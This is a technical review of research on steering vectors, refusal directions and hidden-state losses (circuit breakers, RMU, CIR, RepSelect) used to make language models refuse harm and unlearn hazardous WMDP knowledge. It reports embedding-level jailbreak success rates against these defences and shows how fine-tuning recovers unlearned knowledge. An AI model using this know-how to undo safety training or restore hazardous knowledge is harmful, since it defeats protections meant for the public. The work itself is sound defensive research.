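Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven relations between words, including antonyms, causes and effects, and singulars and plurals. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French and multiple-choice questions in English. Every prompt gave a few worked examples and left the last answer blank. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

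They built two types of vector, each the sum of the last-token outputs of a few attention heads. (A head is one of the attention computations that a layer runs in parallel.) For function vectors, they chose heads by their effect on the answer. They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that it no longer defined a task, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

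$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid \text{scrambled, head replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{scrambled})$$

Concept vectors came from attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if the prompts had different formats. In each of the four models, none of the five best heads by this criterion was among the five best by the other.

Each steering prompt had three antonym pairs, then two English–French translations, then the first word of an unfinished pair. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B continued translating. For "salty", it assigned a 49% probability to the beginning of "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the largest changes in probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added an antonym vector from each format.

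| Vector | From English questions | From French questions | From multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | "sweet" +56 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | Opening bracket +53 |
| Concept | "sweet" +49 | "sweet" +54 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the French function vector transferred the language as well as the relation. The multiple-choice function vector mostly transferred the bracket that comes before an answer letter. Function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did, which suggests a general signal for "foreign language".

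In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, while function vectors from the same question type had an average cosine of 0.90. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared abstract concept would show up in the cosine. But function vectors are plain averages, so they include whatever each format adds. Suppose each format adds a vector of length 3, and each relation adds a vector of length 1 that is identical in every format. If all these added vectors are orthogonal, different relations in one format have a cosine of $9/10 = 0.90$, and the same relation in two formats has a cosine of $1/10 = 0.10$. The measured cosines are therefore compatible with a concept vector that doesn't change between formats.

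Some information about the relation does carry over between formats. Inserting the most effective head's output from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled English open-ended prompts raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average. The gain in the opposite direction was only 0.02. Subtracting each format's average over the seven relations would show how much of the apparent difference between formats is a constant offset.

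Concept vectors look more stable partly because the researchers selected the attention heads used to build them for stability across these same formats. They also tuned the steering settings on antonym prompts, so the example in the table is a favourable one. In a better test, concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym on Spanish antonym prompts. However, concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt rather than introduce one.

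### Vectors that follow vocabulary

Changing the texts can also show that a vector mostly tracks vocabulary. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) computed centred mean differences for 201 mathematical concepts from texts that a language model wrote about each one. These vectors separated texts about their concept from other texts with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, while simple word statistics for the same texts reached 0.98.

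Mathematical concepts have exact relations to test against. For example, every abelian group is a group, but some groups are not abelian. Concepts with closely related definitions had similar vectors, but this pattern disappeared after Gangloff removed what the word statistics predicted. The vectors also did not show which of two concepts includes the other. Texts about $S_3$, the group of rearrangements of three objects, scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers, even though the integers form an abelian group and $S_3$ is not abelian.

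The models did represent such facts. A probe separated true statements of membership from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Gangloff then built new mean differences from questions like "Is x a group?", read them at the object's name, and subtracted the average for non-members. In the smaller model, this raised the AUROC for recognising members from 0.48–0.61 to 0.85–0.89.

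Both vectors are mean differences in the same hidden-state space, so the original vector's poor result is hard to attribute to anisotropy. However, Gangloff changed the texts, the token and the comparison set at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most.

### Seven prompts for one behaviour

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven prompt types for 36 behaviours in the chat version of LLaMA2-7B. The prompt types differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or an answer already filled in. Each behaviour had a set of questions with two possible answers, and the effect of steering was measured as the change in the gap between the model's scores for the desired and undesired answers.

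Steering vectors from each of the seven prompt types moved answers in the intended direction on average, and no type was clearly best. But the answers to about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling error cannot explain these differences, because vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 prompts of one type had cosine similarities above 0.99.

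Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes part of the difference to which token each vector was read from. The vector came from the answer token if the prompt included an answer, and from the token just before the answer position if it didn't. Cosine similarities were at least 0.25 between vectors from prompts with answers and at least 0.32 between vectors from prompts without them, so every similarity below 0.25 was between vectors read at different tokens.

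For each pair of training texts, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine between the pair's difference $d_i$ and the final steering vector $v$. Behaviours with higher cosines had larger steering effects, and steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on fewer questions.

Part of this relationship may come from the length of $v$. If all the differences have the same length and an average pairwise cosine of $\rho$, then with many pairs

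$$\cos(d_i, v) \approx \sqrt{\rho}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert \approx \sqrt{\rho}\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

A behaviour with $\rho = 0.04$ thus gets a vector a quarter as long as one with $\rho = 0.64$. Braun and colleagues mostly added $v$ at its natural length, so behaviours with low agreement were steered more weakly. That could explain smaller effects, but not why some answers moved in the wrong direction. High agreement doesn't prove that $v$ represents the concept either, since a template difference present in every pair would also raise agreement.

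Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for some behaviours. The thesis also reports that a linear discriminant fully separated desired from undesired answers, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence of separability, because the discriminant was fitted and tested on the same 1,000 hidden states. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labelled.

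Mixing formats can also hide a real pattern. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tried to predict steering success by applying a model's output matrix to its intermediate hidden states and counting how often the right answer ranked first. This measure's correlation with steering success was only 0.18 across tasks with different formats, but 0.86 to 0.91 in five models across 24 concepts with matched templates and two possible answers each. Some correlation is expected because the measure and the steering score both concern the same output token.

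Billa also found failures that don't require anisotropy. In Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network recovered the next item in prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," from layer 5 with 91% accuracy, while applying the output matrix recovered none before layer 18. Steering had almost no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24. The information was present at the earlier layer, but not in a form that simple steering could use.

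### Can behaviour identify a direction?

If different vectors have similar effects, perhaps no experiment on behaviour can identify a single correct one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument with a linear approximation. A small push along $v$ changes the output scores by $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of those scores with respect to the hidden state. If another vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

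$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and adding $v_0$ makes no difference to the output.

The algebra is correct, but $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ has to satisfy the equation for every prompt. To show that many inert directions exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how hidden states varied over 200 prompts and found little variation in most directions. But 200 points can vary in at most 199 independent directions, and low variance along a direction doesn't mean that steering along it has no effect.

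The paper's main experiment compared $v$ with $v$ plus a random orthogonal vector, for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The average difference in trait scores was below 0.2 standard deviations. However, the added vector always had length 1 in this experiment, so it may have been too short to matter. When the added vector was as long as $v$, it changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as $v$ did.

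They point out that this change was still only 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as the change from replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. This is weak evidence for inert directions. If every vector changes the output by an amount $a$, and these changes are orthogonal, adding a vector moves the output by $a$, while replacing one vector with another moves it by $\sqrt{2}\,a$, so the expected ratio is 0.71. Qwen's ratios were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73, but Llama's were lower.

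Mean differences and first principal components also had similar effects, even though the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. But two vectors that barely affect a trait would also pass this test. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the orthogonal vector made a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts like those used for extraction. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of the classifier scores, but the measure divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance should lower the measured value.

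The weaker claim, that quite different vectors can have similar average effects, has better support in Braun and colleagues' results.

### Detectors that suppress the concept

A vector can also detect a concept well and steer the model away from it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) computed mean differences at individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Olmo 3 7B. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen gave higher scores to wealth-seeking answers, with an AUROC of 0.97. Adding it made the model less inclined to seek wealth, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

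Torop and colleagues found three such vectors for each of five concepts in all three models, 45 in total, and confirmed the effect on held-out questions. Unlike the problem Braun and colleagues found, this one reverses the average effect, not just the effect on some questions. Torop and colleagues looked for the clearest cases, so the 45 vectors don't show how common inversion is.

Inversion can occur without uneven geometry. Suppose a behaviour depends on $2a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two heads, and the concept raises both by 1. The concept then raises the behaviour by 1, but increasing $b$ alone lowers it, even though $b$ detects the concept perfectly. This could happen if $b$ limits the effect of $a$.

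Torop and colleagues found that steering an inverted head made later heads respond as if the concept were absent. They used this response to decide which vectors to reverse in an existing method that steers the heads with the best detection scores. This change improved results on open-ended answers in 27 of 30 comparisons, by 0.9% to 138%, so inversion seems common enough to matter in practice. The cause of inversion is less clear, but the vectors in the multiple-choice experiment came from answer letters, so some might represent a choice the model had already made, as in Ye and colleagues' account of finished behaviours.

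### Refusal directions that survive rewording

Refusal provides the best evidence that a direction can stay nearly the same when the wording changes. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computed refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B from five separately written prompt sets. Each direction was the difference between the mean hidden states for 11 harmful and 11 harmless requests. The cosines between the directions averaged 0.939 and ranged from 0.888 to 0.974.

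These are mean differences, so a shared offset cannot have produced the high cosines. If each direction is a common part plus an independent part specific to its prompt set, a cosine of 0.939 means that the specific part accounts for about 6% of the squared length, which is very little for 11 prompts per class. But the five sets varied the wording while using the same chat template and last token. Huang and colleagues don't assume that the direction separates refusal from the recognition of harm. A comparison with directions for unrelated concepts would help rule out a common large coordinate as the cause of the high cosines.

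Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used closer controls. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. In each group, one prompt asked about something fictional or unknowable, another asked for something unsafe, and the other two were minimally edited versions of these that the model should answer. For instance, a request for a fictional person's phone number could be paired with one for a real person's private number. They kept only groups in which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the edited versions.

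The average cosine similarity between the hidden states of the two types of refusal was 0.898 in Llama-3-8B and 0.983 in Qwen2.5-7B. For the answerable versions it was higher, at 0.938 and 0.988. The paper argues from this difference that a shared template cannot explain the similarity between the refusals. But a shared template or offset would produce this result, so the comparison shows how high the baseline similarity is and doesn't rule out the template as an explanation.

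Subtracting each answerable prompt from its matching refusal prompt is a much better control because it removes the template. The resulting refusal directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 with each other at the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues also report that each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on their common direction. That projection follows from the same cosine $c$, since it equals $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, and it would be 0.71 even if the directions were orthogonal.

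The two directions were aligned but not interchangeable as detectors. Probes trained on unsafe requests recognised unanswerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, while probes trained on unanswerable requests reached only 58% to 63% on unsafe ones. The edits may also share a surface feature such as word frequency, which would contribute to both directions if fictional names and sensitive targets are rarer than their replacements.

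### Geometry, texts or the model's computation

A separate geometric offset for each format probably explains part of the difference between function vectors. The texts explain the plural-subject failure, and the texts, token and comparison set together probably explain most of the failure of Gangloff's original vectors. Inverted vectors may depend on how later layers use a head's output, and centring or better-balanced texts would not necessarily change that.

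It is still unclear why Braun and colleagues could not steer some behaviours reliably. The pairs for these behaviours may give different steering directions because large irrelevant coordinates vary, because the questions have too little in common, or because the model represents the behaviour differently in different contexts. Standardizing the coordinates before measuring how well the directions agree would help test the first explanation. If the directions still disagreed, large individual coordinates would be an unlikely cause.

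The refusal direction has yet to be tested across formats. Researchers could compute it separately from plain text, another chat template and multiple-choice questions, then check whether each version still changes refusals in the other formats.

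## Training losses defined on hidden states

Refusal directions change little when researchers reword the prompts, so training on hidden states seems a promising way to make a model behave safely. Most losses defined on hidden states have two terms. One changes the hidden states of harmful text, and the other keeps those of ordinary text the same.

### Circuit breakers and RMU

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that harmful answers fall apart while the model is writing them. The loss compares the hidden states $h$ of a frozen copy with the hidden states $h'$ of the model in training:

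$$L = c_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{harm}}, h'_{\text{harm}})\big) + c_2\,\lVert h_{\text{ord}} - h'_{\text{ord}}\rVert_2$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the first term stops affecting training once the old and new states are at right angles. The weight $c_1$ falls by half during training, while $c_2$ rises from zero to the same final value. For models that already refuse harmful requests, the researchers deleted the requests from the training texts and kept only the harmful answers, because the requests might have led the model to produce hidden states for refusal instead.

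The average rate of harmful compliance over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. Scores on a test of conversation quality hardly changed.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), also from 2024, is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as

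$$L = \alpha_f\,\lVert h'_{\text{forget}} - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha_r\,\lVert h'_{\text{retain}} - h_{\text{retain}}\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed during training, and $c$ sets how far away the target is. The forget set contains texts with the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set contains texts that the model should process as before. Zou and colleagues also tried a random target for circuit breakers, but its length needed extensive tuning and it worked less well than the cosine loss.

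### Weaknesses of the cosine and the random target

Suppose again that all hidden states share an offset of length 3, and that each text adds a varying part of length 1 at right angles to it. If training erases a harmful text's varying part, the new state has a cosine of $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ with the old one, so the loss has hardly fallen even though nothing specific to the harmful text remains. To bring the cosine to zero, training has to remove the offset or replace the varying part with one nine times as long that points the opposite way. Meanwhile, the second term of the loss keeps the same offset in place for ordinary text.

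This may not matter much for circuit breakers, which are meant to make harmful answers fail. Removing something that every text needs should do that. It is a bigger problem for unlearning, where the model should lose certain facts and otherwise work normally.

Training can also lower the cosine without removing anything. If it adds a vector at right angles to $h$ and $k$ times as long, then

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

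With $k = 10$ the cosine is 0.10, but the new state still contains the whole original state. RMSNorm then shrinks the original part to a tenth of its usual size before the next layer, so the model's behaviour probably does change. But later fine-tuning only has to remove the added vector to restore the original state.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) saw hidden states grow longer when they trained with a cosine loss. They switched to the dot product $h \cdot h'$ between the hidden states before and after training, which doesn't change when training adds a vector at right angles to $h$. For the same amount of unlearning, the dot product loss damaged the model much less.

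RMU has a different flaw, in the way it draws its random target. According to Dang and colleagues, each entry of $u$ comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, before the vector is scaled to length 1. All the entries are therefore positive. A uniform variable on this interval has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so for two independent targets with $d$ coordinates

$$\cos(u, u') \approx \frac{d \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{d \cdot \tfrac13} = \frac{3}{4}$$

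In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random RMU targets has a standard deviation of about 0.005. Every target is about 30 degrees from the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Two RMU runs with different random seeds therefore push hidden states in similar directions, so repeating a run with new seeds is a weak test of whether the choice of target matters. If the targets' entries had a mean of zero, the expected cosine would be zero.

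It is unclear how much harm the positive entries do, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of RMU's side effects on unrelated questions. Dang and colleagues also tested a variant that adds a random vector centred on zero to the original hidden state, and it had much the same side effects.

### How one weight update affects many texts

A loss on hidden states changes the model through its weights. For one module and one token, the weight update is proportional to

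$$\Delta W \propto g\,a^\top$$

where $a$ is the module's input and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If another text has the input $a'$, the update changes the module's output for that text by

$$\Delta W\,a' \propto (a\cdot a')\,g$$

With the same offset and varying parts as before, $a \cdot a$ is 10 for the target text and $a \cdot a'$ is 9 for an unrelated one. An update intended for one fact therefore changes the output for the unrelated text 90% as much as for the target. Although the offset cancels in a mean difference, it causes a weight update to affect every text.

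Sondej and Yang found a similar overlap in Llama-3.2-1B. They computed the update that would make the model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and compared it with the corresponding update for Spain and Madrid. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.84. This measures the overlap between the updates, not how much the model forgot, although the paper describes it as unlearning the second fact 84% as strongly.

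Their method, CIR, removes common components from both $a$ and $g$ before multiplying them. With $\hat\mu$ as the direction of the mean input and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ as the top principal components, the corrected input is

$$a^{*} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i, \qquad a' = a - (a\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu$$

In this formula, $a'$ is the same text's input without its component along the mean. The gradients go through the same two steps. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the inputs and 36 from the gradients, though results were similar with 12 to 48. They recomputed the components after every pass through the forget set. They left the first token out of the loss because changing its hidden state would disrupt all texts, including harmless ones.

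CIR applies the correction only to the update, and the model still runs on its ordinary hidden states. This avoids the risk of centring hidden states inside a running model, where RMSNorm would magnify whatever remained after the mean was subtracted.

Removing only the mean worked poorly, and removing the first few components of the inputs was crucial. The offset is therefore only part of the problem, because coordinates with large variance can also dominate $a \cdot a'$.

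The clearest comparison used multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on other facts from the same field to see whether the missing knowledge came back. In layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy after this fine-tuning was 57.2% with the circuit-breaker loss and 43.7% when they added CIR. It fell to 37.4% when they also replaced the circuit-breaker loss with MLP breaking, a dot product on the outputs of the feed-forward networks.

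The paper's headline figures are larger. After fine-tuning, CIR had lowered accuracy 30 times as much as the best baseline on the cyber questions and 80 times as much on the biology questions. These ratios are so large partly because the baselines had barely lowered accuracy.

Sondej and Yang also found that forgetting tended to last only if it happened before unlearning did general damage to the model. In 50 runs, later fine-tuning reversed most of the forgetting that happened after the loss on ordinary text had risen by more than 0.1%, a threshold they chose by trial and error. This fits the algebra, since training on almost any text can undo a change that affects all texts.

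### Correcting the loss instead of the update

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, computed the principal components of the forget set's hidden states and tracked movement along each one during unlearning and later fine-tuning. Unlearning mostly moved hidden states along the components with the most variance, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Fine-tuning reversed much less of the movement along components with less variance.

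Their theory, which treats the network as linear near its starting weights, predicts that after $T$ steps of fine-tuning the recovered share along component $k$ is

$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is that component's variance and $c$ is a constant. By the time a component has recovered 90%, one with a hundredth of the variance has recovered about 2%.

They therefore proposed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the mean direction and the top components from the hidden states inside the loss. For RMU, the first term becomes

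$$\lVert P\,h' - c\,u\rVert^2$$

where $P$ is the projection that removes those directions. The table shows results on the WMDP cyber questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 25%. The last column is the loss on Wikipedia text relative to the original model's.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After later fine-tuning | General knowledge | Relative text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
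| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% | 1.000 |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% | 1.207 |
| RMU + loss projection | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% | 1.202 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% | 1.006 |
| RMU + both | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% | 1.006 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% | 1.132 |
| MLP breaking + loss projection | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% | 1.105 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% | 1.001 |
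| MLP breaking + both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% | 1.001 |

RMU hid almost all of the knowledge instead of removing it, since fine-tuning brought accuracy back to within three points of the original. The loss projection alone lowered the recovered accuracy by only 0.7 points. It helped more on a dataset of historical dates, where it lowered accuracy after fine-tuning from 64.3% to 54.9%.

The projection probably does little by itself because it corrects only the gradient $g$ at the chosen hidden state, keeping it out of the top directions. The module's input $a$ still contains the offset and the top components. In the example above, an unrelated text would still receive 90% of the change, though in different output directions. The last column of the table fits this explanation. The researchers stopped each run when accuracy was close to chance, and by then both versions of RMU without CIR had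 raised the loss on ordinary text by about 20%. With CIR, which corrects $a$ as well as $g$, the loss rose by only 0.6%.

Adding the projection to CIR seems to help. Xiao and colleagues compared two MLP-breaking models that had forgotten almost exactly the same amount, and accuracy after fine-tuning was 38.9% with CIR alone and 32.6% with the projection added. When they removed 32 middle-ranked components or 32 random directions instead of the top ones, accuracy was 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as with no projection. The benefit therefore depends on removing the top directions.

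The role of the mean direction is less certain. The paper calls it critical, but accuracy on the cyber questions after fine-tuning was 31.7% when the projection left the mean in and 31.6% when the mean was removed. On the biology questions, leaving the mean in raised accuracy from 26.4% to 35.4%. However, accuracy was 36.7% when the projection removed the mean and one component, and 24.3% when it removed the mean and three components. Because such a small change in the settings has such a large effect, differences between single runs are hard to interpret.

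Sharpness-aware minimisation, which does not use principal components, sometimes did better than the projection. It looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Combined with MLP breaking and CIR, it left accuracy on the cyber questions at 28.5%, below the 31.6% with the projection. The projection did better in the same combination on biology and historical dates.

### Damping the common directions

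Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, replaced complete removal with damping. They take the singular value decomposition of the weight gradient, which gives input and output directions $v_i$ ranked by size $\lambda_i$, and shrink each of the top $k$ directions in proportion to its size:

$$a^{*} = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

Of the $k$ directions, the one with the smallest $\lambda_i$ keeps its full component, and one with $\lambda_i$ a hundred times as large keeps 1% of its component. The same damping applies to the gradients. The default $k$ is 512.

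RepSelect trains the model to lower the log-probability of the unwanted text, which is an ordinary loss on the model's output. When the common directions were not damped, training on this loss could not unlearn anything useful within the allowed damage. Common directions are therefore a problem for weight updates in general, not only for those that come from a loss on hidden states.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five earlier methods, including RMU but not CIR, across three models and five datasets. All six methods had the same limit on how much they could damage performance on ordinary text. After later fine-tuning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best earlier method. For the biology facts in Llama-3.1-8B, RepSelect lowered that probability from 0.160 to 0.017 per token, and fine-tuning raised it to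 0.033.

Two of the datasets, on sycophancy and on answers that encourage cruelty to animals, concern tendencies rather than facts. Sondej and Yang had warned that CIR might not suit tendencies such as deception, because the relevant features may be common across texts and CIR removes common components. RepSelect worked on both datasets, but its effect on cruelty was small. In Llama, the probability of a cruel answer fell from 0.156 to 0.128, then rose to 0.178 after fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues describe the reduction on this dataset as 13% per token, which compounds to almost 100% over a 50-token answer.

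They now recommend a variant that computes the directions from the retain set and divides by $\lambda_i^2$. It approximates

$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\,G\,\Sigma_a^{-1}$$

where $G$ is the weight gradient, and $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances of the inputs and output gradients on the retain set. This is close to applying the Fisher discriminant's correction on both sides. Yet in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, a strong correction of that kind helped probes and made steering worse.

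The two vectors in the update $g\,a^\top$ have different roles, which explains most of this apparent conflict. The vector $a$ acts like a probe because it determines which texts the change affects, while $g$ acts like a steering vector because it determines how the output moves. If the analogy holds, correcting $a$ should matter more. The researchers found roughly this with directions from the retain set, where correcting the inputs ($a$) alone helped and correcting the gradients ($g$) alone barely did. But correcting both was better than correcting either alone in 14 of 15 cases, so the analogy with steering is not exact.

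### Losses that work without these corrections

Unlearning is a demanding use of hidden-state losses because the change must be selective and permanent. Other uses have worked without centring the hidden states or removing components from them.

Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, extended circuit breakers with a triplet loss. A triplet loss compares two distances and requires one to be smaller than the other by a margin $m$. For harmful and benign texts, the two terms are

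$$L_{\text{harm}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h'_{\text{harm}}, \bar h'_{\text{harm}}) - d(h'_{\text{harm}}, h_{\text{harm}}) + m_1\big)$$

$$L_{\text{ben}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h'_{\text{ben}}, h_{\text{ben}}) - d(h'_{\text{ben}}, \bar h'_{\text{harm}}) + m_2\big)$$

where $\bar h'_{\text{harm}}$ is the average new state of the harmful texts in a batch. The first term moves harmful states away from their old positions and towards each other. The second keeps benign states near their old positions and away from the harmful ones. A third term keeps the model's predictions on benign text close to the original. The circuit-breaker loss is a special case that has no term to separate harmful from benign states.

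In Llama-3-8B, the strongest attacks tested, which alter the model's input vectors directly, succeeded on 90% of harmful requests without a defence, 29% with circuit breakers and 12% with the triplet loss. The rate fell to 5% when training also included hidden states from simulated attacks. General abilities stayed about the same. These rates come from a judge that scores whether the whole answer is useful. With another judge, the success rates were 90% for circuit breakers and 66% for the triplet loss, apparently because it counted answers that began harmfully and then became nonsense.

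With Euclidean distance the offset cancels, though a few large coordinates can still dominate the distance. The margin also limits how far states have to move. Training with RepBend, an earlier method with no such limit, lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 75% to 49%, while training with the triplet loss lowered it by only one point.

Other losses are meant to keep a direction fixed during fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and ordinary conversations. During training, they repeatedly recomputed each model's refusal direction as the difference between its mean hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first pass through the data. The fine-tuned models also complied with more harmful requests.

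To reduce the drift, they added a penalty on any change in a hidden state's projection onto the original refusal direction $r$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers, tokens}} \big|\,r^\top h' - r^\top h\,\big|$$

A penalty of $\alpha = 0.1$ or $0.2$ typically preserved more refusals without hurting the new task. With $\alpha = 1$ or $2$, the model was even safer but learned the task less well. The final version applies a strong penalty early in training and adds 1,000 safety-related examples, so part of its benefit may come from the extra data. Slower learning may also preserve refusals regardless of what the penalised direction represents, so the effect of $\alpha$ alone doesn't prove that the drift caused the loss of safety.

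Centring matters little for this loss. The offset cancels in the mean difference that defines $r$, and again in $r^\top(h'-h)$ because the two states belong to the same token. An error in $r$ is also less serious than in unlearning. Suppose $r$ has a cosine of only 0.43 with the true refusal direction because a noisy coordinate makes up the rest. A drift of 1 along the true direction still adds 0.43 to the penalty, unless an opposite movement in the noisy coordinate cancels it. The main drawback is that the penalty also restricts how training can change the noisy coordinate.

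Losses on hidden states can also work better than losses on the output. When Sondej and Yang trained a model by directly lowering the score of each dangerous answer, it could no longer produce the answers but could still pick them out in multiple-choice questions. Losses on hidden states removed both abilities.

### Surface statistics or shared features

These experiments show that uncorrected updates affect features that many texts share. Some of these features are surface statistics, and others are broad topics. Sondej and colleagues translated the top components of the biology forget set into the words they favour. Some components favoured common English words such as "the" and "in", while others favoured "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks". Components with less variance responded to narrow details, such as the name of one virus strain.

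The top components also matched the mean difference between forget and retain texts 20 to 67 times as closely as the low-variance components did. Removing the top components before building a steering vector would discard much of what separates hazardous biology from ordinary biology. That helps when the goal is to forget one fact and leave the rest of the subject intact, but most steering vectors are meant to capture the broad difference.

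The capital cities give the best evidence that wording affects the update. The update for Paris in English had a cosine of 0.84 with the update for Madrid in English, but only 0.04 with the update for the same fact about Paris in Portuguese, where the answer is also "Paris". The cosine was 0.54 for German, 0.48 for Spanish and 0.16 for Russian. An update meant to remove a fact thus depended heavily on the language in which the fact was written. The update seems to depend on the combination of English wording and the idea of a capital city. Sentence structure alone doesn't explain the results, since the cosine was about zero for "The library is quiet" and 0.07 to 0.10 for English facts about chemical composition. However, this evidence covers only one fact in a small model and doesn't include a test of what the model can recall after training.

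Dang and colleagues tested whether a single word could disrupt unlearned models on questions unrelated to the forgotten knowledge. They took general-knowledge questions and replaced one wrong answer with a virus name that appeared often in the forget set. Accuracy fell by 19.0% in models trained with RMU and by an average of 43.3% in models trained with losses on the output. Adding random noise to the retain targets during training recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for RMU. Since models trained with output losses did worse, the geometry of hidden-state losses cannot be the whole explanation.

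Simko and colleagues changed the format of harmful texts by randomly capitalising letters and translating them into five languages. They divided the distance each defence moved the altered text's hidden states by the distance it moved the original's, and took the smallest ratio for each request. These ratios averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers and 0.80 for the triplet loss, where 1 would mean that the defence moved both versions equally. Circuit breakers therefore depend more on the original format. However, the ratio does not measure the model's behaviour, and a defence that moved all texts equally would also score 1.

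None of these tests isolates text length or token position, and length may also affect the scores used to judge unlearning. Sondej and Yang examined 28 of the cyber questions. Among those on which later fine-tuning raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the model learning to guess long answers rather than from knowledge that survived unlearning.
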